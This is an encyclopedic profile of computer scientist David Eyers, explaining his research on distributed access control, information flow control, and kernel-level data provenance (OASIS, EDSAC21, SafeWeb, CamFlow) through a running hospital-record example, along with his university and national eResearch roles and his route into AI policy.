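# David Eyers: distributed systems research from Cambridge to Otago, and the path to AI governance

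## Career and the technical ideas behind it

David Eyers is a computer scientist and professor at the University of Otago in Dunedin, New Zealand. His main field is distributed systems, which are software systems whose parts run on several computers and cooperate by sending messages. He has worked mostly on security, especially on how an organisation can keep control of sensitive data when many programs handle it, including some that belong to other organisations. He also co-authored a 2023 paper, with the AI researcher Alistair Knott as first author, proposing that before developers release a generative AI model to the public, they should have to supply a tool for detecting its output.

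Eyers has spent much of his career on software that lets people check whether rules have been kept, and this connects his work on distributed systems to AI governance. A rule about software does little unless somebody can find out whether a company has followed it. For example, a hospital may promise that patients' names never leave its own computers, but if its software doesn't record where the names went, neither the hospital nor an inspector can tell whether the promise was kept.

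Eyers says on a University of Otago website that he came to AI policy through this interest in accountability. A sabbatical in the United Kingdom in 2018 revived it and led to joint research on cloud law and accountable systems. Through that research he joined the steering committee of Otago's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy (CAIPP), and from there a project on social media governance under the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body. An older university directory entry, *Associate Professor David Eyers*, lists security, cloud computing, provenance and data sovereignty among his areas of expertise, but not AI. His current university profile lists AI alongside cybersecurity and eResearch, the use of advanced computing by researchers in every discipline.

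### Career

Eyers took a combined degree in computer engineering and mathematics at UNSW in Sydney, then moved to the University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory for his PhD. Ken Moody supervised him, and he worked closely with Jean Bacon, another researcher there. He submitted his dissertation, *Active privilege management for distributed access control systems*, in June 2005, and the laboratory issued it as a technical report a year later (Eyers, 2006). It deals with granting and withdrawing permissions across many computers at once.

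Compliance was already a large part of his work. Eight of the eighteen publications Eyers listed in the thesis were with Bacon and Alan Abrahams, mostly on software for storing and checking business contracts, obligations and rules. The first dates from 2002, sixteen years before the sabbatical he credits with reviving the interest.

His first full postdoctoral post, also at Cambridge, continued in this direction. It dealt with contract-driven architectures, in which a machine-readable statement of each party's duties and permissions guides what the software does. Eyers says the post strongly influenced his continuing interest in compliance checking, in law as applied to computing, and in deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Ordinary program code specifies what a program does and has no natural way to express what someone must do. Because a person can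 break a rule such as "delete the patient's address within thirty days", software that checks compliance has to store the duty and its deadline separately from the action, so that it can detect when the action has not been taken.

Eyers's second postdoctoral post was on SmartFlow, a project funded by the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. The team developed techniques for controlling where data travels inside a system and applied them at a National Health Service cancer registry through software called SafeWeb.

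Eyers joined Otago as a lecturer in computer science in 2011. He kept up his British connection as a visiting research fellow on CloudSafetyNet, another project with the same funder, which led to the work on data provenance that later produced the CamFlow system. He was a full professor by July 2023, when, according to the University of Otago, he gave his inaugural professorial lecture, "Head in the clouds: the passing front of a new computing paradigm".

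Much of his work at Otago has little to do with security. He and colleagues in energy research compared people's diaries of their activities at home with their metered electricity demand, and studied how large a household battery needs to be to smooth out the peaks. In networking, he co-wrote the SUSS paper, which appeared at the SIGCOMM conference in 2024. The aim was to shorten "slow-start", the opening phase of an internet connection, in which the sender begins with a little data and raises the rate as acknowledgements come back. He has also spent a good deal of time helping others with research computing, and became chair of the university's eResearch Advisory Group in 2012.

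### Posts in 2026

The academic staff elected Eyers to the University Council, Otago's governing body, for 2025–2029. He still held the seat in mid-2026, and the Council's July papers record him as present at the 9 June meeting (University of Otago, 2026). He sits on the Council's Finance and Budget Committee, Health and Safety Committee and Appeals Board, and is an observer on the Digital Technologies Committee.

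The university's profile also still lists Eyers as a director of New Zealand eScience Infrastructure (NeSI), which gave researchers across the country access to powerful computers and help using them. He says he joined its board in 2022, and NeSI's *Te Ara Paerangi Future Pathways Green Paper submission* lists him among six directors. NeSI stopped being a separate body on 1 July 2025, when its people, services and technologies moved into REANNZ, the Crown-owned company that runs the national research and education network (NeSI, 2025). His directorship almost certainly lapsed with the merger, since the Council's register of interests, dated February 2026, does not list it and instead lists his membership of a REANNZ Strategy Advisory Group.

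Eyers took part in the merger as Otago's member of the Transition Advisory Board, according to *A bright future for publicly funded eResearch infrastructure*, a presentation by REANNZ's chief executive (McEwen, 2025). The board chose what McEwen called a "lift and shift" approach, in which NeSI's staff would largely keep the same roles in the same places on the first day and the new organisation would work out its strategy afterwards. A Strategic Advisory Group, presumably the one on which Eyers now sits, is supporting that later stage, according to REANNZ's *Annual Report* (2025). MBIE, the ministry responsible, put the combined funding at $13.93 million a year under a five-year contract in *New era for digital research infrastructure* (2025), a modest sum for a national service that covers high-performance computing, training, network links and the development of AI capability.

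### One patient record, several organisations

On his staff page, Eyers cites electronic health records as an example of why large public services need his kind of research. A single imaginary record is enough to introduce the techniques.

Suppose a woman has a biopsy, and the hospital's laboratory enters the result in her record. Her surgeon needs the result that afternoon, and her family doctor needs it within the week. A regional cancer registry, which counts cases and tracks how patients fare, needs the diagnosis and the date. A university team studying survival rates wants figures from the registry but should not learn her name.

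Each of these organisations runs its own computers and keeps its own staff lists, and no single administrator is in charge of them all. The machines that handle the record form a distributed system and have the usual problems of one. Messages arrive late, and a computer at the family practice may be off when the result comes through. Programmers more often handle these problems in middleware than in each application separately. Middleware is software that sits between the applications and the network and supplies shared services such as messaging and security. A security check in the middleware also covers every application above it, including those with mistakes in them.

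One common service of this kind is publish/subscribe messaging. The laboratory's software publishes an event, such as "biopsy result ready", and the middleware delivers it to each receiver that has subscribed to events of that kind. The laboratory does not have to keep a list of recipients, so if the registry opens a second office, the office can subscribe without anyone changing the laboratory's program. But the laboratory's staff no longer know exactly who receives their results, so somebody has to decide who may subscribe and which parts of an event each subscriber gets. The registry should get the diagnosis, for example, but probably not the surgeon's notes.

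#### Who may read the record

Access control determines who may read or change a piece of data. The crudest method is to keep a list of names for each record. In a hospital with thousands of staff and many more patients, such a list goes out of date every time the shift changes.

With role-based access control, the hospital grants permissions to a role, such as "treating doctor", instead of directly to individuals. People can act in the role if they meet its conditions, which they prove by presenting credentials, digital statements that the holder has some status or right. A surgeon might need one credential showing that she is a registered doctor, another that the hospital employs her, and a third that this patient is in her care. When the patient moves to another team, only the third credential has to change.

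Taking a permission away is harder than granting it. Suppose a computer at the family practice accepts the surgeon's hospital credentials at nine, and she leaves the hospital at noon. She can keep reading the record there until the practice's computer is notified that the hospital has revoked her credentials. The practice could check with the hospital at every access, but this is slow and locks everybody out when the hospital's server is down. The hospital could issue credentials that expire after an hour, but a dismissed employee might then keep access for up to an hour. Or the hospital could publish the revocation as an event, and every computer that relies on the credentials would receive it because it had already subscribed. In his thesis, Eyers took this last approach, combining access control with publish/subscribe messaging so that permissions could change with circumstances.

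#### Where its contents may go next

Access control checks who may read a record, but it doesn't control where the information goes next. An assistant who is allowed to read a woman's biopsy result could paste it into a spreadsheet and email that to a friend at the university, disclosing her name even though every access check passed. A programmer's mistake can also leak data, for example when a missing line of code lets a web page show one patient's results to another.

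Information flow control deals with this by attaching labels to data and checking them whenever the data moves, not only when somebody first reads it. In the example, the laboratory's software gives the biopsy result a label meaning "identifies a patient". Any program that reads the result takes on the label, and so does anything the program writes afterwards, including the spreadsheet. When the assistant presses "send", the system compares the label with what the destination may receive. The university address isn't cleared for data that identifies patients, so the system blocks the message.

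Taken strictly, this would also stop the registry from sending the university anything useful, because its survival figures come from labelled records. The registry therefore gives one small program the privilege of removing the label after it has discarded the names and added up the cases. Confidentiality then depends on that program being correct. If it leaves a postcode and a birth date in the output, the system will let them out. But an auditor can read one short program closely instead of reading every application.

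SmartFlow used a decentralised form of the technique, in which the hospital and the registry can each create their own labels and decide which programs may remove them. This suits organisations that want to cooperate without giving each other control of their data. But a program that reads a thousand patients' records can collect a thousand labels, and may soon have hardly anywhere it is allowed to send data. Programmers therefore have to split their software carefully into parts that each handle as little data as possible.

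#### What happened to it

Six months later, the registry's annual tables show the wrong type of tumour for the woman in the example. Nobody has broken a rule and no data has leaked. The registry's staff want to know how the error got in, but they can't find out from a list of permissions or a label.

For that they need data provenance, a record of where data came from and which programs and people handled it. Each time a program reads or writes something, the system notes the item, the program and the account running it. These notes form a branching graph, since one file may feed many others. The staff start from the faulty table and work backwards through the script that produced it and the file the script read, until they reach the laboratory's original entry. The entry turns out to be correct, so the fault lies in the script. They then work forwards from the script to find every other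 table it has spoiled. An inspector can use the same graph to check whether anything derived from the woman's name ever reached the university.

How far to trust the answer depends on how complete the record is. If a clerk photographs the screen, the record can't show where the photograph goes. A complete record is also sensitive, since it shows who looked at whose medical file and when. Completeness depends largely on where the recording takes place. If each application keeps its own record, a single application that records poorly leaves a gap. CamFlow, the system that Eyers worked on from New Zealand, works inside the kernel, the core of the operating system through which programs reach files and the network, so it can cover programs whose developers never considered provenance. From there, he writes, it can also block an operation before it happens, which makes the line between recording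 and preventing less sharp than the example suggests.

If the hospital rents its computers from a cloud company instead of owning them, the company's staff and software stand between the record and everyone who uses it. The notice for his 2023 lecture, Eventfinda's *Inaugural Professorial Lecture*, describes the cloud provider as "an additional stakeholder" and links his provenance work to the resulting demands for protection against attackers who try to smuggle data out and for data sovereignty, the principle that data should stay under the authority of the country or people it came from. A New Zealand hospital renting storage abroad would need to know which country its patients' records are in and be able to show it.

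## Access control and information flow control at Cambridge

Eyers's thesis was largely about the delay between a hospital revoking a surgeon's credentials and the change reaching other organisations' servers. Checking with the issuer each time a credential is used is slow and puts a growing load on the issuer. The common alternative was for the issuer to sign credentials cryptographically as digital certificates, which any server could verify without contacting the issuer.

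A signature proves that the issuer once made a statement, but not that the statement still holds. Certificate issuers therefore also publish revocation lists, which servers fetch from time to time. Eyers pointed out that certificate software often checks these lists less thoroughly than programmers assume, and that one server may check at every use and another once an hour. The method also suits only credentials that rarely change, since the issuer has to sign one statement to grant a right and another to cancel it.

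Richard Hayton began the access control project OASIS, the Open Architecture for Secure Interworking Services, at Cambridge in the mid-1990s. In OASIS, a server that relies on a credential registers its interest, and the issuer sends it a message if the credential's status changes. This is a "push" design, whereas a server that fetches lists has to "pull" the changes. Hayton described a suitable kind of messaging but did not specify how to connect it to the access control system. Eyers wrote that nobody had got it working before because the design included no way to deliver messages at large scale.

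OASIS rules have a compact logical form. For the hospital example, a rule might be:

on_duty(d)\*, registered(d), in_care_of(p, d)\* ⊢ treating_doctor(d, p)

Doctor *d* may act as the treating doctor of patient *p* if every condition to the left of the ⊢ sign is true. The conditions can be roles the doctor already holds, long-lived certificates such as a medical qualification, or outside facts the system looks up, such as the time of day. An asterisk marks a membership condition, which must stay true for as long as the role is active. If the patient moves to another team, the doctor immediately loses the role and any other role that depended on it. But "registered" has no asterisk in this rule, so a doctor who is struck off during a shift keeps the role until the shift ends.

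### Heartbeats and lost connections

Eyers designed EDSAC21 to deliver the messages. The name is short for Event-driven Distributed Scalable Authorisation Control and also refers to EDSAC, the Cambridge computer of 1949. When a node (a server in the network) activates a role that has a membership condition, it subscribes to revocation events for the relevant credential.

If no revocation arrives, either nothing has changed or the connection has failed. To tell these apart, the nodes exchange heartbeats, which are numbered messages sent at a fixed interval. A node that misses a heartbeat treats itself as disconnected and suspends its activities or revokes the roles that depend on credentials held elsewhere.

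Suppose a family practice's server fetches the hospital's revocation list every hour, on the hour. If the hospital revokes a surgeon's role at 9:01, the server still accepts the role until 10:00. The delay can be as long as 60 minutes, and it averages 30 if revocations come at random times. If the practice instead uses EDSAC21 with, for illustration, a heartbeat every ten seconds, the server receives the revocation as soon as the network can deliver it. If the connection fails just as the hospital sends the revocation, the next heartbeat doesn't arrive, and the server stops accepting the role within about ten seconds.

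The server could get the same protection by polling every ten seconds, but if it relied on 1,000 credentials and asked about each one separately, it would send 360,000 queries an hour. With heartbeats, its connection would carry 360 an hour, however many credentials it relied on.

The drawback is that a network fault can now lock out people who have done nothing wrong. A disconnected node can still make decisions that need only local information, but the other nodes have to treat the sessions it hosts as invalid. When it reconnects, it has to request all its roles again because it may have missed revocations. An attacker who could disturb the heartbeats might shut down a clinic without stealing any credentials. Eyers and András Belokosztolszki, a colleague at Cambridge, had proposed marking some conditions so that a brief loss of contact would not trigger immediate revocation. This would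 help a doctor who is cut off, but it could also let a dismissed employee keep access for longer.

The messages are sensitive too, since they show who holds which role and when. Eyers and his colleagues worked on encrypting individual fields in an event, so that several organisations could share one messaging network without reading each other's confidential data. An intermediate server without the key can still forward an event according to its type, but it can't filter on the encrypted field, so it forwards some events further than necessary.

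### Roles that exclude each other

Some permissions are risky only in combination. Eyers's example was an online message board where the same person might both post messages and moderate them. Dynamic separation of duties lets a person hold either role but not both at once, which is less restrictive than barring every moderator from ever posting. This is easy to enforce on one computer, but in a distributed system, one server might make somebody a moderator just as another lets her post, and neither would have a complete list of her roles.

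EDSAC21 handles this with two-phase role activation. A node first publishes a request to activate a role at a stated future time. Any node where the activation would break a rule publishes a negative vote. If no negative vote arrives by the deadline, the requesting node activates the role and publishes a confirmation.

The process takes four heartbeat intervals, or "ticks". If a node sends a request during tick *n*, every other node should have it by the end of tick *n* + 1. The nodes check it during *n* + 2 and send back their votes during *n* + 3, so the role can become active at *n* + 4. With the ten-second heartbeat above, this would take about 40 seconds, which is a long time for a doctor in an emergency. A shorter interval would reduce the wait, but Eyers recommended that it be at least as long as both the longest acceptable policy calculation and the longest time an event should take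 to reach every node. When several networks join in a federation, the wait rises to seven ticks of a slower common clock. Roles without dynamic constraints skip the vote and become active immediately.

Asking first also prevents accidental revocations. Access control software sometimes tries several routes to the role a user wants. If each attempt took effect immediately, the search could revoke other people's roles, and an auditor would have trouble telling those revocations from deliberate ones.

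### What the thesis tested

The health-record system in the thesis ran on OASIS, not EDSAC21. Eyers's research group built it with Clinical and Biomedical Computing Limited, a Cambridge company, as a prototype for the National Health Service (NHS). A patient or doctor logged in to a web portal, which used a central index to find where parts of the record were held. The index stored little more than each part's heading and the address of the organisation that held it. The portal then fetched the chosen part from that organisation. The portal, the index and the organisation could each apply their own access rules. Even the index needed some, because the name of a psychiatric hospital can reveal a diagnosis.

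The designers left it to qualified staff to compare the parts side by side. Combining the parts automatically would have required every hospital to agree on what its data meant, which the designers thought unrealistic. According to Eyers, the NHS began trials of a similar architecture in August 2004. The OASIS prototype lacked fast revocation, the feature that had motivated OASIS. A second OASIS system, which controlled access to shared teaching material at two Scottish universities, also lacked it. Eyers acknowledged that fast revocation would have made both systems more secure.

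Eyers tested EDSAC21 in two small experiments, each with three nodes. One controlled access to location data, as a first step towards using the system in a Cambridge laboratory where staff carried tracking devices called Active Bats. "Alice" asked three times for the position of "Bob", whose own node applied his rules. She received nothing with no role active, an approximate position after activating a general role, and a precise position after activating a more trusted one. The coordinates in the printed output appear to be in Sydney, so he probably used invented positions rather than live readings from the laboratory.

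The other experiment dealt with workflow, the permitted order of tasks in a job that several people share. It used a sample order-processing workflow from an industry body. User A began the order, then delegated one task to user B. When B tried to take the role of liaising with the client while A held it, A's node voted against the request and B's node dropped it. Later, A moved on to entering the order, and B tried to write a rejection message for the same order. A third node, which tracked the permitted paths, blocked the attempt. Roles that needed a vote became active four ticks after the request, as designed.

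These experiments show that the protocol can enforce such rules, but not that it works at the scale Eyers had in mind. He warned against concluding from three nodes that the approach is scalable, and he named vote counting as a possible bottleneck. He also assumed that every node could be trusted. Because a single negative vote could stop an activation in the prototype, a hijacked node could have stopped other people from activating their roles.

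In his concluding chapter, Eyers conceded several other gaps. He had not worked out how to distribute new rules to the nodes, or how to switch to a new version while the system was running. A node whose request failed had no built-in way to find out why, so a doctor might learn only that she couldn't have the role. He had also not built a network-wide audit log, though the messages could have supplied one.

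### Checking contracts against policy

Access control normally responds only to requests, but Eyers described in the thesis how EDSAC21 might also handle a duty with a deadline. For example, when a nurse in an emergency department starts assessing a patient, the system queues a delayed request for a role called "automatic classification" on behalf of the computer. If the nurse classifies the patient in time, the computer's request fails. If not, the computer takes the role and the case follows an exception path, where the nurse can still correct the classification. OASIS had no equivalent for such obligations.

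Alan Abrahams, who wrote the contract papers with Eyers and Jean Bacon, completed a Cambridge doctorate on software for electronic commerce in 2002. Two of their joint papers from that year are about comparing business contracts with an organisation's policies, and their later ones include work on monitoring and enforcing electronic contracts. If a hospital's policy forbids storing patient records abroad and a draft contract lets a supplier keep backups in another country, software can find the conflict before anyone signs. But to check whether the supplier deletes the backups on time, software has to monitor the contract while it is running, and it needs a trustworthy record of what the supplier did.

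On his University of Otago page, Eyers connects his postdoctoral work on contract-driven architectures with his interest in "abstractions that help map human-level to machine-level concerns and vice versa". For contracts, this mapping is often the hard part. A computer can check "within thirty days" against a clock, but it can check "with reasonable care" only after someone defines the phrase in measurable terms, and the parties may disagree about the definition.

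### SmartFlow and the label rule

Eyers's next project, SmartFlow, used information flow control, and the formal rule behind its label checks is short. Treat a label as a set of tags, and write S(A) for the secrecy tags on A. Data may flow from A to B only if

S(A) ⊆ S(B)

This means B must have every secrecy tag that A has. When B is a person or a program, its tags are the ones it is cleared to receive.

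Suppose the biopsy result in the hospital record has the tag *patient*, and the surgeon's notes have the tags *patient* and *notes*. The cancer registry has clearance for *patient* only, so it may receive the result but not the notes. The university has clearance for neither tag, so it may receive only data with no secrecy tags. If a program combines the result with the notes, its output carries every tag from both, so the registry can't receive it. The privilege of removing a tag is called declassification.

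Tags can also protect the reliability of data, in which case the rule is reversed. A program may accept only input that carries the tag *checked by laboratory*. Combined data keeps that tag only if every piece of it had the tag, since one unchecked result can make a table unreliable.

SmartFlow's researchers took the technique in two directions. DEFCon, which has the stricter security model, was designed for systems that process a rapid stream of events for many clients. The program of USENIX (2010) lists it for that June's conference in Boston, with Eyers still at Cambridge. In their slides for *DEFCon*, Migliavacca, Papagiannis and colleagues included ordinary bugs, malicious code and third-party code among the possible causes of a leak. DEFCon therefore isolates the parts of a program from each other and lets them communicate only through labelled data. Isolation usually slows a system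 down, so the researchers combined checks before the program runs with checks while it is running. In a test with financial data, the delay was significantly lower than with a traditional approach, according to the technical report *DEFCON* (2010).

### SafeWeb at the cancer registry

*SafeWeb* (Hosek, Migliavacca and colleagues, 2011) argued that strict systems are demanding for ordinary programmers. They sometimes block harmless flows, which forces developers to restructure their applications, and many depend on modified programming languages that are hard to maintain. The team, which again included Eyers, assumed that application code might be faulty but not malicious, and accepted that SafeWeb could miss a few leaks that only deliberately evasive code would cause. Eyers's staff page dates SafeWeb to 2010, but the team presented it at the Middleware conference in Lisbon in December 2011.

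They built it for the Eastern Cancer Registry and Information Centre, an NHS body that wanted a web portal for hospital cancer teams. Only the team treating a patient should see that patient's details. Figures for a team could go to every team in the same region, and figures for a region could go to everyone. A bug in an ordinary website connected to the main database could have exposed the entire registry.

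In SafeWeb, one program inside the registry's private network reads the main database and attaches labels, another combines the records, and a third stores the results. A message broker passes an event to a program only if the label rule allows it. The program that combines records runs in a restricted mode of the Ruby language, where it can't open files or network connections. SafeWeb then sends a read-only copy of the results to the public-facing part of the network, so that a fault in the website can't alter the registry's data.

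The website keeps a label on each number or piece of text it handles. When it joins two pieces of text, the result carries both labels. Just before sending a page, SafeWeb compares the page's labels with the user's privileges and blocks the page if they don't match. The researchers considered giving each patient a separate label, but used one per hospital team because that was enough for the registry's policy.

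Hosek and colleagues tested SafeWeb by putting bugs like those in a public database of software flaws into their own portal. In three tests, they deleted an access check, made the login ignore capitalization so that the accounts "mdt1" and "MDT1" shared privileges, and removed part of a check so that a team could see other patients at the same hospital. SafeWeb blocked the disclosure each time. In a fourth, they made the program that combines records mix data from different hospitals. Each mixed record then carried the labels of several teams, so nobody could open it, which protected the patients but would also shut out a doctor who needed the record. The tests are good evidence that SafeWeb protects against familiar mistakes, but the developers chose the bugs themselves, and no outside group had yet built an application on SafeWeb.

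The protection made the portal somewhat slower:

| Measurement | Without SafeWeb's protection | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the front page | 158 ms | 180 ms | +14% |
| Time to process one event | 73 ms | 84 ms | +15% |
| Events processed per second | 4,455 | 3,817 | −14% |

Hosek and colleagues reported the last change as 17%, which is the loss divided by the lower figure instead of the original one. The extra delay matters more here than the lost capacity because the portal handled far fewer events than the system could process.

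They hoped SafeWeb would make security audits shorter. An auditor had to examine only 280 of the portal's roughly 3,100 lines of code, which were the programs with special privileges and the code that assigned privileges to new teams. But SafeWeb's own 3,851 lines also had to be correct, so for a single application of this size, the auditor would have more code to read than without SafeWeb. With a second such application, the auditor would have less to read overall, because one audit of SafeWeb could serve both.

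## Data provenance and cloud security at Otago

SafeWeb ran on computers that the cancer registry controlled, but an organisation that moves to a cloud service shares the provider's machines with other tenants. Providers keep tenants apart with virtual machines, which each behave like a separate computer, or with containers, which are lighter because they share one operating system kernel. Both methods keep a hospital's records away from other tenants' programs, but they do little to help when the hospital wants another application to use some of the records, because the hospital then loses control over where that application sends them.

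CloudSafetyNet, the British project that Eyers joined as a visiting fellow, brought flow labels into this setting. Jean Bacon, Eyers and colleagues published "Information flow control for secure cloud computing" as a journal article in 2014. Pasquier, Singh and colleagues (2015) then described a working version for Linux in *CamFlow*. In their example, a patient goes home from hospital with sensors that send readings to a cloud service. The readings carry secrecy and integrity tags, as in SmartFlow, and medical researchers may receive them only after a program has checked the patient's consent and anonymised the data. When one program starts another, the new program inherits its labels but not its privileges, so a program can't escape its labels by launching a copy of itself.

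The kernel checks the labels at every system call, which is a program's request to open a file, start another program or use the network. Middleware checks them on messages between machines. The hospital therefore has to trust the provider's operating system, but not the applications running on it. The system can also log every attempted flow, whether allowed or refused. Pasquier and colleagues wrote that there was no way to establish whether cloud providers were keeping to their contracts, and suggested using this log as evidence.

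CloudSafetyNet was also the name of a monitoring system for cloud platforms. *Towards Tracking Data Flows in Cloud Architectures* (2020) objected that its tags identify an application but not what the data means. An administrator might learn that data from a hospital's application had reached another tenant, but not whether that data included anything sensitive, such as a biopsy result.

FlowWatcher, a 2015 system whose lead author was Divya Muthukumaran, addressed the same kind of bug as SafeWeb, in which a missing check shows one user's data to another. SafeWeb's developers had to build the website on their own software, but FlowWatcher works with an unmodified website. It is a proxy, a program that carries all traffic between the website and its users. The operator writes a short policy stating who owns each piece of data and which requests change that. If a patient uploads a letter for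 her doctor, FlowWatcher records that only the two of them may see it and picks out items in it that are likely to be unique. If one of those items later appears in a reply to somebody else, FlowWatcher treats it as a violation.

The team built a prototype for the Nginx web server and tested it on published security flaws in six popular web applications. *FlowWatcher* reports that short policies could mitigate the flaws. The method depends on the data being distinctive. The word "negative" appears in thousands of test results, so finding it in a reply proves nothing. The method would probably also miss the letter if a website reworded it before showing it.

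### How CamFlow builds a graph

CamFlow began as software for enforcing labels and grew into software for recording provenance. Thomas Pasquier led the main papers, first from Cambridge and later from Harvard and Bristol, and Eyers co-authored them from Dunedin. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that can record the activity of every program on a computer from start-up to shutdown.

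CamFlow relies on Linux Security Modules, a standard part of Linux that provides hooks, which are points in the kernel's code where an added module can run before the kernel carries out an operation. When a program asks to read a file, the kernel makes its ordinary permission checks and then calls each module in turn. CamFlow runs last so that it doesn't record a flow that another module has blocked. Linux had no suitable hook for outgoing network packets, so the team used the kernel's packet filter for those. CamFlow identifies a packet by details such as its sequence number and the two machines' addresses. If both machines run CamFlow, an analyst can usually match the packet in the two records and join the graphs.

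The graph has three kinds of node: data objects such as files and packets, running programs, and the users on whose behalf the programs run. Each flow of information between two nodes becomes an edge. Suppose a script at the registry reads a file of cancer cases and writes annual totals to a second file, and a mail program sends the totals to a university. Leaving out the users and the permission checks, and with arrows that follow the data, the graph is:

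cases v0 —read→ script v1 —write→ totals v1 —read→ mailer v1 —send→ socket v1 —send→ packet

The socket is the kernel's end of a network connection, and the numbers are versions. Without versions, a script that read a file and then wrote to it would create a loop in which each depended on the other, and nobody could tell which came first. CamFlow avoids this by adding a new node when an object takes in new data. If the script later corrects the file of cases, the corrected file becomes "cases v1", and the totals still lead back to "cases v0", the version the script used.

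The kernel cannot observe what the script does with the data internally, so if the script reads ten files and then writes five, the graph connects every output to all ten inputs. CamFlow similarly assumes that whenever data flows into or out of a program, data may also have moved through any memory that program shares with others. This creates false links, but the opposite assumption would miss real ones. Programs can add their own detail. For example, an administrator can change one line in a web server's configuration to have CamFlow attach each entry in the server's log to the version of the program that wrote it.

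### Blocking an operation

A record of this kind is useful after a leak, but the registry would rather prevent one. Adam Bates, who later worked on CamFlow, had already built a system that did a check whenever a program tried to send data out. It searched the graph backwards for confidential data among that data's ancestors. Each search took 21 milliseconds on a graph of 6.5 million nodes, and the time grew with the graph.

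*Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes CamQuery, an extension that reverses the direction of the search. An administrator marks "cases v0" as confidential, and the mark moves forward along the edges as the computer runs. The programmer supplies two short functions. The kernel runs one for each edge that leaves a node, to copy the mark from the node to the edge, and the other for each edge that arrives at a node, to copy the mark from the edge to the node. The mark passes from the cases to the script, the totals, the mailer and finally the socket, so nobody has to search the history to find out whether confidential data reached the socket.

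In the published example, a mark that reaches a socket triggers a warning. The kernel runs these functions before it carries out the operation, so a query can also block the transmission. This is similar to SafeWeb's label check, but the programmer can also choose which kinds of edge carry the mark, and the graph records how the mark reached the socket.

CamQuery can also run the same query in an ordinary program outside the kernel, which is safer for heavy calculations. That program may not run until after the data has gone, so it can only detect a violation. Blocking has also been limited to a single machine. To enforce a policy across several, each machine would need proof that the others were running unaltered software with the same rules, which Pasquier and colleagues listed as an unsolved problem.

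### Speed and upkeep

Both papers report how much longer common jobs took with CamFlow running. The team used different computers and Linux versions in the two years, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

| Job | Recording, 2017 | Recording, 2018 | Recording and leak check, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacking the Linux source code | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Compiling Linux | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Simulated email server | 11% | 14% | 15% |

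The slowdown occurs only when a program calls on the kernel. Compiling spends about a tenth of its time in the kernel, while the email test spends 85% and makes 253,000 system calls a second. Some individual calls slowed down a lot. In 2017, asking for a file's details took twice as long, though the increase was only from 0.39 to 0.78 microseconds. Among the tests of cloud software, the Apache web server handled 12% fewer requests per second, and the largest drop was 22%, for one operation in the Redis data store.

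Once CamFlow is recording, the leak check adds very little time. Recording and checking together added less than three microseconds to each operation for which Pasquier and colleagues published a time, compared with 21 milliseconds for Bates's search. Other queries added far more time. One that signed the graph cryptographically, so that an auditor could detect tampering, made the email test 78% slower, and the team called it impractical at scale.

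Two of the 2017 authors had worked closely on earlier provenance systems, PASS and LPM, and had abandoned both because they couldn't keep them up to date with new releases of Linux. PASS altered 87 of the kernel's existing files and LPM altered 74. CamFlow altered nine, and Pasquier and colleagues reported moving it across several major Linux versions with a few hours' work. They hoped it would eventually become part of the standard kernel.

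It is doubtful whether anyone is still doing that work in 2026. The CamFlow website describes the software as "actively maintained", with support from the University of British Columbia, but the statement is undated and the site's list of publications stops at 2020. CamFlow released version 0.8.0 on 29 November 2021, and there is no clear sign of a later release. The code is still free to download, but users have to install a modified kernel and, according to the site, the project lacks the resources for extensive testing.

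### Containers and hardware

Provenance can also reveal an intruder, because an attack leaves an unusual pattern in the graph. In a preliminary trial in the 2018 paper, a program trained on the normal behaviour of three applications detected 100%, 90% and 50% of the attacks on them, with no false alarms.

PACED (2022), whose lead author was M. Abbas, applied the idea to containers. Linux gives each container its own "namespaces", which are separate views of the computer's files, programs and network. An attacker who finds a flaw in this separation can escape the container and reach the host computer. Researchers had described many such flaws, but nobody had presented a general system for detecting escapes. PACED finds the events in the provenance graph that cross from one namespace to another. A rule called "privileged_flow" then flags reads and writes that connect a namespace with few privileges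 to one with more. The rule detects the crossing itself, so it doesn't need a description of each flaw in advance. PACED reports escapes while the system is running and works with both Docker, a common tool for running containers, and Kubernetes, which manages large numbers of them.

All of these tools depend on a kernel that nobody has tampered with, and in a cloud the provider controls the kernel. Eyers also worked on using hardware to reduce this dependence. SCONE (2016), by Sergei Arnautov and colleagues, runs Docker containers under Intel's SGX, a processor feature that encrypts part of a program's memory so that even the operating system can't read it. CAP-VMs (2022), by Vasily Sartakov and colleagues, uses CHERI, a processor design in which every reference to memory carries limits that the hardware enforces. The result is what Eyers's University of Otago page describes as a new container-like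 structure, meant for sharing data as well as isolating it. SCONE can stop a provider from reading a hospital's data, but not from falsifying a provenance record that comes from the kernel. For that problem, the 2017 CamFlow paper recommended a security chip that measures the software as the computer starts, so that an outsider can check whether the kernel is the expected one. The recommendation was meant for cases where somebody presents the record in court.

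### What an auditor can learn

By 2016, Pasquier and Eyers had turned to legal duties, publishing "Information Flow Audit for Transparency and Compliance in the Handling of Personal Data" that year. "Data provenance to audit compliance with privacy policy in the Internet of Things" (2018), by a larger team that included the legal scholar Julia Powles, proposed using provenance to check whether connected devices and the services behind them keep to their privacy policies. In related work, the group had considered how a cloud-connected smart home could show that it followed the French data protection agency's guidelines.

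To audit a rule in this way, somebody first has to restate it as a property of paths in the graph. Take the rule that patients' records may reach the university only after anonymisation. If A is the file of records and B is the connection to the university, the rule becomes

∀p: A ⇒ B, anonymiser ∈ p

which means that every path p from A to B must pass through the anonymising program. Other rules forbid a node instead of requiring one. Pasquier and colleagues gave an example from American financial law, where an auditor might check that nobody had opened a company's figures in a text editor between their creation and the official filing.

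CamFlow can publish the graph through messaging middleware as it grows, so the auditor can have software subscribe and test each new edge instead of waiting for an annual inspection. Pasquier and colleagues report that one such application used about 5% of processor time and a few hundred megabytes of memory. If the software detects a breach, the stored record helps the organisation find the cause and work out whom to notify. When a patient asks for her data to be deleted, staff can also follow the graph's edges forward from the original file to find the copies and reports that programs made from it.

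An organisation under audit usually wants to prove that something did not happen, which requires a complete record. A missing link in the graph can hide a leak, and a false one can wrongly implicate a program. CamFlow had both problems. It used Linux hooks designed for access control, and the CamFlow team added a patch after other researchers showed that the hooks missed some flows of information. CamFlow also drops events when the memory for new records fills up on a busy machine, but it counts the losses, so an auditor can tell that the graph is incomplete. One setting saves space by recording three reads of a file as one, which would mislead an auditor counting how often a clerk had looked at a patient's result.

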